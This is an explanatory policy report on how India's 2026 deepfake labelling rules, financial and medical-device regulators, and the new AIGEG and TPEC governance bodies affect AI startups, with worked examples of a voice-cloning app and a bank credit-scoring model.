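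JSA says the two-hour deadline applies to law-enforcement requests, but MeitY, in its answers, ties it to complaints about intimate content and impersonation. The difference matters to a small company because anyone can file a complaint at any hour.

Social media companies with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask users, before they post, whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows content that breaks the rules has failed its due diligence and puts its safe harbour at risk. The amendment also requires these platforms to screen content automatically, where previously they only had to "endeavour" to do so.

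Few startups have 5 million users, and the threshold applies only to services that mainly let users interact with each other, so it probably wouldn't cover a popular image generator without a social feed. Startups will still be affected, because large platforms are likely to check uploads partly by reading the metadata that generation tools embed. If a customer's advertisement lacks proper metadata, a platform may delay or mislabel it, and the customer will blame the tool that generated it.

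### The spring 2026 draft

The 30 March draft that would make MeitY's advisories binding was part of wider changes to the IT Rules. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) set a 14 April deadline for comments. The ministry later extended it to 29 April and then to 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology extended consultation*.

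The second extension came with a new proposal on labels. A visual label would need "continuous and clearly visible display" for as long as the content lasts, instead of "prominent visibility". ThePrint reported that a notice in the opening seconds of a video would no longer be enough. A 30-second advertisement with an AI-generated actor would carry its label throughout, while a competitor's advertisement with a human actor would carry none. The proposed wording, which Deccan Chronicle printed, covers only visual displays, so audio would still need just the disclosure at the start. The continuous label was only a proposal, although Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, describes it as something platforms "must now" provide.

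Press and digital-rights groups objected mainly to the rule on advisories and to wider government oversight of news. Human Rights Watch (2026) warned that the government could treat ordinary users who comment on current affairs like registered news publishers. Nadkarni reports that the Editors Guild of India and DIGIPUB, an association of digital news outlets, demanded "unconditional withdrawal". The Software Freedom Law Centre predicted digital censorship on an unprecedented scale.

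Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments to the Information Technology* (2026) also called for the draft amendments to be withdrawn. MeitY had presented them as procedural clarifications, but the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes technology companies, argued in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that they were substantive. This is true at least of the rule on advisories.

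MeitY did not withdraw the draft, but it does not appear to have brought the continuous label into force by early December 2026. The government's 6 August description of its deepfake rules pointed to the existing framework and its shorter removal deadlines, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported that an official said later that month the ministry might notify the rule on advisories separately.

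The ministry has continued to issue advisories. In early December, it asked platforms to show users the government takedown notices that affect their posts, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The overdue consultation paper on AI regulation also covers deepfakes, so the labelling rules could change again. A startup that makes video tools would lose little by designing a label that can stay on screen throughout the video.

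### An example: a small voice-cloning app

Suppose a six-person company runs a voice-cloning app. A user uploads a minute of speech and types a script. One model encodes the voice's pitch, tone and accent as a list of numbers, and another uses them to generate the script in that voice. The app keeps each recording for 30 days and gives the user a link to share. The app therefore creates and hosts content, and the February rules apply to both activities.

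The best time to stop misuse is before the app copies the voice. The rules do not expressly require proof of the speaker's consent, but they require measures against deceptive impersonation. The app could ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud and compare that recording with the voice sample. This would stop someone from cloning a politician's voice from a video clip. It would also turn away a patient who has lost her speech and wants to recreate her old voice, so the company would need a manual process for such cases.

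The next check is on the script. A filter can catch threats, sexual content and obvious scams. It can't easily classify a line like "Ma, I've lost my phone, please send the money to this number", which could come from a fraud or a television drama.

Each finished recording then needs a spoken disclosure at the start and embedded metadata that identifies the app. This interferes with some legitimate uses. For example, a film-maker who orders forty short lines of dialogue would get a disclosure on each one, and the rules do not make clear whether a single disclosure at the start of the finished film would be enough. The company cannot solve this by selling a version without the disclosures.

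The app also needs a complaints channel with a named grievance officer, and a way to suspend accounts and disable links without destroying evidence. The 2021 rules require intermediaries to preserve removed material for 180 days, so the app must exempt this material from its ordinary 30-day deletion.

#### Meeting a two-hour deadline

If a woman complains about a sexual recording in her cloned voice, the app would have two hours to disable it, even at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or three and a half people working 48 hours each. Allowing for holidays and sickness raises that to about five. If each costs ₹50,000 a month, the annual bill is ₹3 million (about $35,000).

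Most small companies will look for something cheaper. The six employees could take turns being on call for urgent complaints, which would add little expense but disrupt their sleep. Or the app could automatically disable a recording when someone complains, and an employee could review it in the morning. The amendment encourages this by providing that a company does not lose its safe harbour for removing content to comply with the rules. But then anyone could take a rival's advertisement down overnight by filing a false complaint.

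Nanda expects the deadlines to cause this kind of over-removal and to burden small platforms most, possibly keeping some out of the market. Freshfields also questions whether two hours is practical. If the company delivered each recording as a download and kept no shareable copy, it would have little to take down. It would still have to answer complaints and deal with the offending account, and it still could not remove copies already circulating on WhatsApp.

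#### What labels and metadata can do

Anyone with a basic audio editor can cut off the spoken disclosure in seconds. Metadata is nearly as easy to lose, because many services discard it when they compress an upload, and playing the recording aloud and recording it on another phone produces a copy without the original metadata.

LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?*, a repost of a newspaper explainer, discusses C2PA, an industry standard that attaches a signed history to a file. The signature makes tampering evident but does not stop anyone from removing the whole record. An official cited in the explainer says the government does not endorse any single standard.

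The app could add a watermark, a pattern of changes to the sound that people cannot hear but the company's software can detect. A good watermark usually survives ordinary compression, but heavy noise, speed changes or re-recording can destroy it. A platform without the right detector will not find it.

A company is not necessarily in breach if a user strips the markers, since the rules require embedding only where feasible and forbid the company itself from enabling removal. The more serious weakness is that fraudsters can run freely available voice models on their own computers without adding markers. Labels will help honest users and platforms sort ordinary content but will do little against frauds punishable under section 66D.

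### Court orders on AI likenesses

A startup that follows every labelling rule can still lose a lawsuit over personality rights, which let people control the commercial use of their name, face and voice. No statute sets these rights out, so Indian judges have built them from privacy law and the law against passing off goods as someone else's. Managing IP's *Regulating synthetically generated information* describes a "flurry" of such cases over AI impersonation in the Delhi and Bombay High Courts.

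The Bollywood actor Kartik Aaryan sued several e-commerce and social media companies, seeking ₹150 million (about $1.7 million) in damages. On 15 April 2026, Nadkarni reports, the Bombay High Court indicated that it would order the removal of deepfake videos, voice clones and unauthorised merchandise. This was to be a "John Doe" order, which binds people the claimant cannot yet identify. Six days later the Delhi High Court barred defendants from using AI tools to exploit the name, image, voice and gestures of the Telugu film star Allu Arjun.

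The Delhi court made its order after hearing only Arjun's side, so it is weak authority on how far these rights extend. Neither court decided whether a company is liable merely for supplying the tool. Both claimants are famous, and an ordinary person might find it harder to show that her voice has commercial value. Even so, a startup could receive such an order before it can argue its case, and would have three hours to remove any recordings it hosts.

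A label showing that Aaryan did not record the advertisement does not help much here, because it does not give anyone permission to use his voice. The voice-cloning company should get each speaker's written consent to commercial use and refuse celebrity voices unless the customer can show a licence. India Briefing's *Deepfake Governance in India* (2026) also includes consumer protection law among the risks for companies, and a fake endorsement would be an obvious case. The business that ran the advertisement would be the first target, but it might well try to recover its losses from the startup that made the voice.

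## What financial and health regulators ask of AI startups

A startup that sells fraud-detection software to a bank usually needs no licence from the RBI. It will still spend a lot of time on the RBI's rules, because the bank passes them on through the startup's contract, along with its own duties under the DPDP Act. Suppliers to stockbrokers face similar indirect pressure from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), and suppliers to insurers face it from the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI).

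Hospitals also pass duties to their suppliers, but a startup whose software diagnoses disease may need its own licence under rules administered by the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), the national drug regulator. None of these regulators has a seat on AIGEG.

### How a bank passes on its duties

The main binding document, RBI's *Reserve Bank of India (Commercial Banks – Managing Risks in Outsourcing) Directions, 2025*, makes a bank responsible for its service providers' actions and for any customer information they hold. Older IT contracts had to comply by 10 April 2026 at the latest, three days before MeitY created AIGEG. Bhardwaj (2025) explains in *RBI's Outsourcing Directions, 2025* that non-bank lenders have parallel directions, under which their boards also remain fully accountable.

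The RBI tells banks what to put in IT outsourcing contracts. Among other things, the startup has to:

- let the bank's auditors and the RBI's own officers inspect it;
- get the bank's consent before using a subcontractor, which could include the company whose model it builds on;
- accept liability for leaks of customer data;
- store data only in India where other rules require it, which may rule out sending customers' details to a model hosted abroad;
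- help move the service to a competitor if the bank leaves.

The bank must also report a cyber incident to the RBI within six hours of the service provider detecting it. If a startup notices a break-in at midnight and tells the bank at 5 a.m., the bank has one hour left. Contracts are therefore likely to give the startup much less than six hours to tell the bank.

How a startup sells its product affects which terms apply. The IT chapter covers only "material" outsourcing, where a failure could seriously affect the bank or its customers. It excludes software that a bank buys on a licence or subscription, even if the vendor modifies it at the bank's request. But it includes cloud computing, and the RBI lists software delivered over the internet as a cloud service. A startup that installs its product on the bank's computers therefore has a good case for being excluded, but it is less clear whether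 the exclusion covers a subscription service that runs on the startup's own servers. A cautious bank will probably ask both kinds of startup to sign the full set of terms.

A startup that processes loan applications for a bank comes under a separate chapter on financial services. If the bank ends that arrangement, it must tell the Indian Banks' Association why. This lets the association keep a caution list for other banks, so the startup could lose other customers too.

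Before signing, the bank has to assess the supplier's experience and whether it could meet its commitments "even under adverse conditions", which could be hard for a company with a year's cash left to show. The RBI offers some relief on audits by letting several banks share one audit of a common IT supplier, and by letting a bank accept a recognised international certification instead of auditing the supplier itself.

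### What the RBI has done about AI

These outsourcing rules apply to AI, though they weren't written for it. The RBI's main study of AI is the August 2025 *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence*. Pushpak Bhattacharyya of the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay chaired the committee. The report contains 26 recommendations, along with the seven principles that MeitY's committee borrowed. Some recommendations are meant to help companies, such as sandboxes for testing AI and support for Indian models. Others would add controls, including AI audits and specific protections for consumers, according to Law.asia's *RBI issues FREE-AI framework as roadmap for finance sector*.

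The report is still advisory. The RBI has come closest to acting on the report's controls with its guidance on model risk, which it issued on 3 December 2026. Its first draft, in 2024, covered only credit models. It published a broader draft in June 2026, citing the growing use of AI (RBI, 2026).

The final guidance covers banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*. They should sort their models by risk, and a board committee should approve those in the highest tier. People should be able to override an AI model or switch it off. Lenders should also arrange independent validation of models they buy, even if the supplier has had them certified. A certificate may spare a startup a security audit, but it won't replace this validation.

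Guidance is weaker than a direction. RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the June draft, mostly uses "should" where the outsourcing directions use "shall", and provides that directions prevail if the two conflict. Few banks will want to ignore it, though, because RBI inspectors may ask them to explain why.

The June draft went into more detail on AI. A bank would need enough technical documentation from the supplier to validate the model. If the supplier did not disclose enough, the bank would have to reduce the risk, for instance by limiting how it used the model. This is a problem for the many Indian startups that build on another company's model, since they can't hand over documents that their own supplier keeps secret. The draft also warned that suppliers' updates can change how a model behaves. A startup should check which of these details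 are in the final text, and ask its model supplier for notice of updates either way.

In another draft, released in July 2026, the RBI proposed that banks and other lenders set up board-level data governance committees and control how they share data with third parties, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). These rules could add to the paperwork.

### Brokers and insurers

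Since February 2025, SEBI's regulations have made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of their AI tools, whether they built or bought them. SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, repeated this in August 2026, as IANS reported in *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026).

SEBI consulted on detailed AI guidelines in June 2025 but has not yet issued them. Pandey was still promising them "soon" in November 2026, according to Prokerala's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets* (2026). They are to cover mandatory disclosures, accountability and human supervision of critical decisions. *AI Roulette*, by the lawyer Dewan, supports SEBI's plan for tiered rules because AI's risks in this market are opaque and potentially catastrophic. Tiers should also help startups that sell low-risk tools, such as software for a broker's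 internal paperwork.

Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) discusses who pays when an algorithm gives an investor bad advice. Under the existing rule, an investor with a valid claim would seek compensation from the adviser. The adviser could then try to recover the money from the startup that supplied the algorithm, and the outcome would largely depend on their contract.

IRDAI appears to have no AI-specific rules. Its chairman, Ajay Seth, raised AI-related risks in November 2026 and criticised demands for personal data before customers see a premium quote, according to Business Standard's *Irdai chief flags insurers seeking personal data before premium quotes* (2026). That criticism is a warning for startups that build quotation tools.

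IRDAI's general rules already limit some uses of AI. Under its 2024 circular on health insurance, an insurer can't reject a claim without approval from an internal review committee and must tell the customer which policy terms it relied on. A startup's model can sort claims or recommend a rejection, but it can't reject a claim on its own.

| Document for the financial sector | Status in early December 2026 |
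|---|---|
| RBI outsourcing directions, November 2025 | Binding on commercial banks |
| RBI committee's report on responsible AI, August 2025 | Advisory |
| RBI model-risk guidance, December 2026 | Final, but guidance and not a direction |
| RBI data governance proposals, July 2026 | Draft when published; comments were due by 17 August |
| SEBI rule on responsibility for AI, February 2025 | Binding on the firms SEBI regulates |
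| SEBI AI guidelines | In preparation |
| IRDAI health insurance circular, 2024 | Binding on insurers, but not specific to AI |

### An example: a credit-scoring model sold to a bank

Suppose a twelve-person startup wants to sell a bank a model that scores small-business loans. The model learned from past loans which patterns tend to precede a default. It uses an applicant's repayment history, bank deposits and existing debts to estimate the chance that she will default, then converts this into a score. The startup built the model itself, so it can at least document how it works.

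#### Before the purchase

The bank examines the startup's finances, security and subcontractors. It then has to validate the model, typically on past loans from the bank's own records that the startup has never seen. If the model gives each of 2,000 such loans a 5% chance of default, about 100 should have defaulted. If 180 did, the model understates the risk for this bank's customers, even if it performed well elsewhere.

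The test covers only the loans the bank made, because the bank does not know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model can therefore look accurate while repeating the bank's past mistakes about whom to refuse. The June draft asks banks to look for bias and unfair treatment of particular groups. Removing gender or caste from the data is not enough, because a postcode or type of business can stand in for either.

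A model that affects thousands of borrowers would probably fall in the highest risk tier, so a committee of the bank's board would have to approve it. The draft allowed up to three months after validation just to put the report before the committee or its delegate. If a startup sells the model to five banks, each bank should validate it separately, since the RBI's provision for shared audits does not cover validation. A small company could easily run short of money while it waits.

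#### When the bank uses the model

The outsourcing directions forbid banks from outsourcing the decision to grant a loan. A startup may supply a score, but the bank must set the cut-off and keep control of the decision. This does not seem to rule out automated decisions inside the bank, because the June draft expressly provides for human oversight of them.

In its guidance, the RBI tells lenders to consider reviewer fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. A reviewer who approves 300 recommendations a day may stop reading them. A useful product would show the reviewer the main reasons for each score and flag cases where the model's confidence is low.

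#### When a customer complains

RBI rules on fair lending have long required banks to give refused applicants the main reasons in writing. If a bank refuses a shopkeeper a loan because a computer scored her 610 against a cut-off of 650, it is not enough to tell her that her score was too low.

For a simple model that adds up points, the startup can calculate the reasons exactly. Compared with a typical applicant at the cut-off, she might lose 35 points for missed payments and 20 for irregular deposits, and gain 15 for low debt. In a more complex model, the effect of one factor depends on the others. Different methods can then divide the same score differently, so any list of reasons is an approximation. The June draft would allow such a model with extra testing and limits on its use.

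The shopkeeper replies that the missed payments belong to another person with the same name. Nobody can check this unless the startup has kept the data and the version of the model that produced her score. Correcting the error raises her score to 645, which is still below the cut-off. A bank officer might reasonably approve her anyway, because shops often have irregular deposits around festivals.

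The bank has to handle this complaint itself and cannot send the customer to the startup. If the bank rejects the complaint or doesn't reply within 30 days, she can go to the RBI's ombudsman. The startup's contract with the bank will give it a shorter deadline. If the startup caused the error, the bank may ask it to cover the cost.

### When health software needs a licence

Since April 2020, India has regulated software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating a disease. This includes an app that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, but not one that only books appointments or sends bills.

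A startup's marketing can affect whether its app counts as a medical device. An app that records sleep for general wellness is probably not a device, but it could become one if the startup advertises that it detects sleep apnoea. Chatbots are harder to classify. A chatbot that explains what diabetes is resembles a textbook, but it comes close to diagnosis if it reads a user's symptoms and suggests that she has the disease.

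The binding rules are the Medical Devices Rules, 2017, which sort devices into four classes from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). For devices made in India, state authorities license classes A and B, and CDSCO licenses classes C and D. Some simple class A devices need only registration. CDSCO also licenses imports of every class. In October 2025 it published draft guidance on how the rules apply to software.

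To get a licence, the startup needs a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its product. It also has to submit a technical file with evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. If no similar device is on the Indian market, the startup may first have to run a clinical investigation and get separate permission.

The rules set deadlines for the authorities, which are the most useful figures available on timing:

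- For class A devices that need a licence, the state authority has 45 days.
- For classes C and D, CDSCO has 60 days to inspect the manufacturer and another 45 days to decide once it has the inspection report, or about three and a half months in all.
- For imports, CDSCO has nine months.

Actual approvals can take longer, especially if CDSCO asks for more evidence. Preparing the file also takes time, and for a startup's first product this may well take longer than the official review.

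Updates are particularly difficult for AI. The licence holder needs approval before making a major change, including a design change that affects the device's performance or intended use. Retraining the X-ray model on new images could well count as a major change, since retraining is meant to change the model's performance. A startup used to releasing updates every week would have to combine its changes into fewer, larger releases.

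Even if a product is licensed, the hospital and its doctors can still face negligence claims if they rely on a wrong result. They will probably ask the startup for proof of its licence, evidence that the model works on patients like theirs, and a promise to cover certain losses. A startup that supplies an unlicensed appointment tool will mostly see contract terms on privacy and security.

### How the demands compare

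A startup that sells the same document-reading model to a bank, a broker and an insurer will answer many of the same questions three times, because each customer remains responsible for what it buys and will want evidence of testing and security. The startup can reuse much of that evidence.

| Regulator | Explaining decisions | Human review | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBI | Banks give the main reasons for refusing a loan (binding) | Lenders should be able to override AI models or switch them off (guidance) | Cyber incidents within six hours (binding) |
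| SEBI | Investment advisers disclose their use of AI to clients (binding); wider disclosures planned | Planned for critical decisions | Cyber incidents within six hours (binding) |
| IRDAI | Health insurers cite the policy terms behind a rejected claim (binding) | A committee approves each rejected health claim (binding) | Cyber incidents within six hours (binding) |
| CDSCO | Evidence of performance and instructions for use, with no general duty to explain each result | Depends on the use that the licence covers | Suspected unexpected serious adverse events within 15 days (binding) |

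The rules on explanations differ by sector, which affects how a startup designs its product. A bank needs reasons specific to each applicant, and an insurer needs to link its decision to a clause in the policy. An investment adviser has to tell clients how much it uses AI, which a standard notice can mostly cover. For a medical device, test results across many patients matter more than an explanation of why the model flagged one scan.

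SEBI's plans for human review seem to repeat much of what the RBI already recommends. IRDAI's rule is stricter but narrower, since it requires a person to approve every rejection of a health claim but doesn't cover approvals. Under the medical device rules, a startup with a licence for a tool that assists radiologists needs approval for the new use before it can sell the tool as a replacement for them.

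The three financial regulators and CERT-In set largely the same reporting deadlines. If a startup serves a bank and an insurer, one security breach could lead to reports to the RBI, IRDAI and CERT-In on the same morning, with each customer asking the startup for the facts in its own format.

But these six-hour rules cover cybersecurity failures, and an AI model can do harm without one. If an update made the credit-scoring model refuse hundreds of good borrowers, the bank would have to deal with their complaints but probably would not have to file an incident report. The RBI's committee has recommended reporting AI incidents too, but this is not yet required. A medical device company has a broader duty, because it must report a suspected unexpected serious adverse event whether a hacker or a model error caused it.

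## AIGEG and its expert committee: members, mandate and powers

AIGEG's job includes making the requirements of the RBI, SEBI, IRDAI and CDSCO consistent with each other and with MeitY's rules. But it can't overrule a regulator or give orders to a startup, so its influence depends on who sits on it and on whether ministries and regulators act on its advice.

### Two proposals for two bodies

The government built AIGEG out of proposals for two separate bodies. MeitY's committee recommended one of them, the AI Governance Group, in the India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025. It was to be a small, permanent body to coordinate AI policy across ministries and regulators. The committee reasoned that AI affects every sector, but India has no single regulator for new technologies.

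The other proposal, for an AI Economic Council, came from *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter in the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, Economic Survey 2025-26. One of the council's most urgent tasks would be to "calibrate the pace of AI adoption", because unchecked automation could destabilise a country with so many workers. The Survey also supported MeitY's governance group, but proposed that the council be separate from it.

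In a statement quoted in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the government says AIGEG "gives formal effect to institutional recommendations" in both documents. This overstates the match, since the government merged the two bodies and left out important parts of each.

MeitY's order gives the group nine tasks. Six come almost word for word from the Guidelines:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sector regulators, and oversee issues that cut across sectors;
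- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms are held accountable for complying with local laws;
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors;
- promote responsible innovation and the beneficial use of AI in key sectors;
- study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws;
- develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance.

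The other three come from the Survey:

- work with industry and others on a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, including which jobs and places it will affect, and how far it will replace workers or assist them;
- sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer";
- assess effects on the labour market in advance, and plan for workers who have to change jobs, taking account of informal work, differences in skills and differences between regions.

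The order leaves out the Survey's toughest ideas. The Survey called for every major AI deployment or policy proposal to show a credible path to a net social and economic benefit. It also called for strict limits on surveillance, worker monitoring, algorithmic discrimination and opaque decisions. Elsewhere in the chapter, it proposed transparency reports like those of social media companies and the registration of AI products, so that the government could track how fast AI was spreading.

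Suppose a startup sells voice agents that replace call-centre staff. Under the Survey's principles, a major rollout would have needed evidence of its benefits and a plan for the displaced workers. Under MeitY's order, the group may study what happens to call-centre jobs, but the startup does not have to prove anything or register its product. Registration would have been a nuisance for a small company that changes its software every few weeks.

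The merger helps startups because the same people now have to settle any conflict over how fast companies should deploy AI. A separate economic council might have urged companies to slow down while the governance group urged them to deploy, leaving startups to guess which would prevail. The drawback is that nobody on AIGEG has the sole job of arguing for workers.

### Who sits on the group

MeitY signed the order on 13 April 2026 and announced the group on 16 April. The order names ten members by their posts. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chairs the group, and junior IT minister Jitin Prasada is vice-chair. The ministry's secretary, its most senior official, is the convener, who organises the meetings and coordinates the work, according to Tech Observer's *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy*. MeitY therefore holds three of the ten seats, including the two with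 the most control over the agenda.

The table compares the order with the membership that MeitY's committee had suggested in the Guidelines, which it described as illustrative.

| Seat | Suggested in the Guidelines | AIGEG |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | IT minister |
| Vice-chair | None | Junior IT minister |
| MeitY's officials | Yes | Yes, the secretary |
| Telecommunications; science and technology | Yes | Yes, both secretaries |
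| Home affairs; external affairs | Yes | No |
| Economic affairs (part of the finance ministry) | No | Yes, the secretary |
| Principal Scientific Adviser | Yes, as chair | Yes, as a member |
| Chief Economic Adviser | No | Yes |
| NITI Aayog (the government's policy think tank) | Yes | Yes, its chief executive |
| National Security Council Secretariat | No | Yes, a representative |
| Regulators and similar bodies | Seven named as examples | None |

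Replacing a scientific adviser with a minister gives the group more political weight. But the minister in charge of MeitY, which writes the IT Rules, now chairs the body meant to reconcile MeitY's policies with those of the rest of government. Nadkarni notes that Vaishnaw is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, so he can speak for more than one ministry but may have little time for the group.

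The seats for economic affairs and the Chief Economic Adviser, whose office prepares the Survey, reflect the group's new economic role. But the labour ministry has no seat, although all three tasks taken from the Survey involve jobs. The health ministry is also missing, as is the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which officially recognises startups and is handling the dispute over copyright and AI training. None of the three was on the Guidelines' suggested list either.

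AIGEG can presumably invite other officials when it needs them, though the order doesn't mention this. The order also doesn't set a quorum, a budget, a meeting schedule or a deadline for any of the nine tasks.

### Whether the group can bind anyone

Nothing in the order gives AIGEG power over a company. The order is an office memorandum, which ministries use to record administrative decisions. It rests on the IT minister's approval, cites no Act and contains no penalties. A deputy secretary signed it and sent copies to the group's members and to offices within MeitY.

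For startups, the most worrying part of the mandate is issuing guidelines to hold firms accountable. It isn't clear whether these guidelines would be for companies or for the officials who supervise them, but either way they would concern compliance with existing laws. Like a ministry advisory, a guideline would not create a legal duty by itself, though a court might take it into account.

AIGEG also has limited authority over the rest of the government. The IT minister set it up, without the Cabinet approval given to the Empowered Technology Group, another coordinating body, created in 2020 for technologies that need large public spending (Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser, *Constitution of an Empowered Technology Group*, 2020). Cabinet approval would not have let AIGEG fine a company, but it would have given the group more weight with other ministries, because every ministry shares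 responsibility for what the Cabinet decides. If AIGEG and a ministry can't reach a compromise, the matter would have to go to the Cabinet.

*MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (Tech Observer, 2026) calls AIGEG "the decision-making body". This is accurate if it means that AIGEG decides on policy, which others must then turn into law. Officials seem to see its role the same way. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that, before AIGEG had announced any work, officials expected it to "push for" a legal framework for AI companies.

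### How its advice could become a duty

Suppose AIGEG concluded that every text chatbot should tell users they are talking to a machine. The February 2026 labelling rules cover only audio and visual content, so they would not require this. A startup with a customer-service chatbot could ignore AIGEG's conclusion until a ministry, a regulator or Parliament acted on it.

#### A ministry amends its rules

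MeitY could add the disclosure to the IT Rules. It would normally publish a draft, collect comments, revise the text and notify the final version in the official gazette. The labelling rules became binding about four months after MeitY published the draft. MeitY's secretary and both of its ministers sit on AIGEG, so advice from the group could reach the ministry's drafters quickly.

But a rule can't go further than the Act that authorises it. The IT Rules place their duties mainly on intermediaries, and not every chatbot company is one. On 29 July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether a company is an intermediary depends on the nature of its service and the functions the service performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). This leaves a startup to classify itself. If it is not an intermediary, an amendment to the due-diligence rules might not apply to it.

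MeitY's draft rule from spring 2026 would require intermediaries to follow the ministry's written advisories or risk losing their safe harbour. If the rule takes effect, the ministry could reissue AIGEG's advice as an advisory without amending the rules each time. This is probably the quickest way the group's views could become binding on startups, and it would leave them little time to object.

#### A regulator issues directions

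The RBI could direct banks to make their chatbots identify themselves. The direction would bind the banks, which would then put the requirement into their contracts with startups. It would not affect a clothes shop's chatbot.

The central government can give SEBI and IRDAI directions on policy under their founding Acts, and it can direct the RBI in the public interest after consulting its governor. The order doesn't transfer these powers to AIGEG, which can recommend a direction but can't require one. AIGEG is more likely to influence the regulators informally, particularly through the secretary for economic affairs, who usually also sits on the RBI's board.

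Regulators also work at their own speed. The RBI has only just finished the model-risk guidance that it first drafted in 2024.

#### Parliament passes a law

An Act could cover every chatbot in India, even if its maker is not an intermediary and does not sell to banks. It could also create new penalties and give a regulator the power to impose them. A ministry would first have to draft a bill and get the Cabinet's approval, and then both houses of Parliament would have to pass it. The government might also need to write rules before the main duties could start.

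This can be very slow. The DPDP Act's main duties will start almost four years after Parliament passed it. A short law on chatbot disclosure could be much faster, but founders would still know about it in advance.

Contracts could bind startups sooner than any of the three. If AIGEG published its advice on chatbots, a cautious bank could copy it into a contract with a startup the same week. The startup would then be contractually obliged to follow the advice, and could lose the bank's business for ignoring it, even though no law required it to comply.

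### The expert committee

The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises AIGEG. MeitY created it on 13 April, the same day as the group, under a separate order, *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026). News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) recorded the public announcement on 18 April. Some reports say MeitY announced one body or the other on 13 April, the date on the orders.

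The committee has six members:

- the secretary of MeitY, who chairs it;
- Balaraman Ravindran, who also chaired the committee behind the Guidelines;
- Rajat Moona, director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar;
- a representative of Nasscom;
- a representative of the Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body for data protection and cybersecurity;
- a representative of the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology (MAIT), which speaks for makers of electronics and computer hardware.

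TPEC's job is to supply AIGEG with expertise, brief it on matters of national importance, and advise it on new AI capabilities and on India's diplomacy. It should also identify risks and gaps in regulation, and follow AI policy abroad. In a press release carried in FintechBizNews' *TPEC To Support India's AI Governance Architecture*, MeitY said that AIGEG would set "the strategic direction" and TPEC would provide "subject matter guidance".

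The Guidelines suggested a wider range of experts, including specialists in technology law, public administration, national security and law enforcement. The committee's two computer scientists and three trade bodies don't obviously cover that range, although a trade body could send a lawyer. No consumer group, trade union or civil liberties organisation has a seat.

The same official chairs TPEC, convenes AIGEG and runs MeitY, the ministry that would write many of the resulting rules. This should help good advice from TPEC reach AIGEG and the ministry quickly. It also makes TPEC less likely to tell AIGEG that MeitY's rules are the problem. For instance, if startups told TPEC that the two-hour deadline for intimate content was unworkable, they would be complaining to a committee chaired by the head of the ministry that set it.

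#### Who speaks for small firms

No startup association has a seat on TPEC. The committee that wrote the Guidelines included Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT, a think tank that promotes Indian software product companies. Neither he nor anyone in a similar role is on TPEC.

Nasscom is the closest thing startups have to a representative. Many startups are members, and it runs programmes for them. Its position in the copyright dispute would suit many of them. DSCI is unlikely to add a very different view, because Nasscom founded it. MAIT's members mostly sell hardware.

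But Nasscom also represents India's large IT companies and the Indian operations of foreign ones, and their interests sometimes conflict with those of startups. If a startup builds a medical chatbot on a large company's model and the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the startup will want the supplier to share the liability, while the supplier will want its contract to exclude that liability. Both companies could be Nasscom members, so Nasscom might well suggest a compromise to TPEC or avoid the question.

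Compliance costs raise a similar problem. An annual audit costing ₹1 million (about $12,000) is a minor expense for a large company but would use up 40% of a ₹2.5 million grant. Someone on the committee needs to work out how much of a startup's funding compliance would take, but the order doesn't assign that task to anyone.

AIGEG's order gives startups a slightly better chance of being consulted. It requires the group to work on the ten-year roadmap with "industry and other stakeholders", which could include startups directly. TPEC has no instruction to consult anyone, and neither body has to publish its advice.

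### The missing regulators

The main public criticism of AIGEG has been that it has no sector regulator as a member. Nadkarni reported in April that the absence of the RBI, SEBI, the telecoms regulator, the competition regulator and the Data Protection Board had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. The Guidelines' suggested list included all five, along with the Indian Council of Medical Research and the University Grants Commission, which oversees universities.

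The criticism is strong because coordinating sector regulators is part of the first task in AIGEG's order. A startup that sells to a bank has to satisfy both MeitY's rules and the RBI's, and if they conflict, the RBI will need to agree to any solution. Without a seat on AIGEG, the RBI may not hear of a proposal until after the ministries have settled on it. AIGEG's members may also not know how an RBI inspection works, or why a bank asks its suppliers for so many documents.

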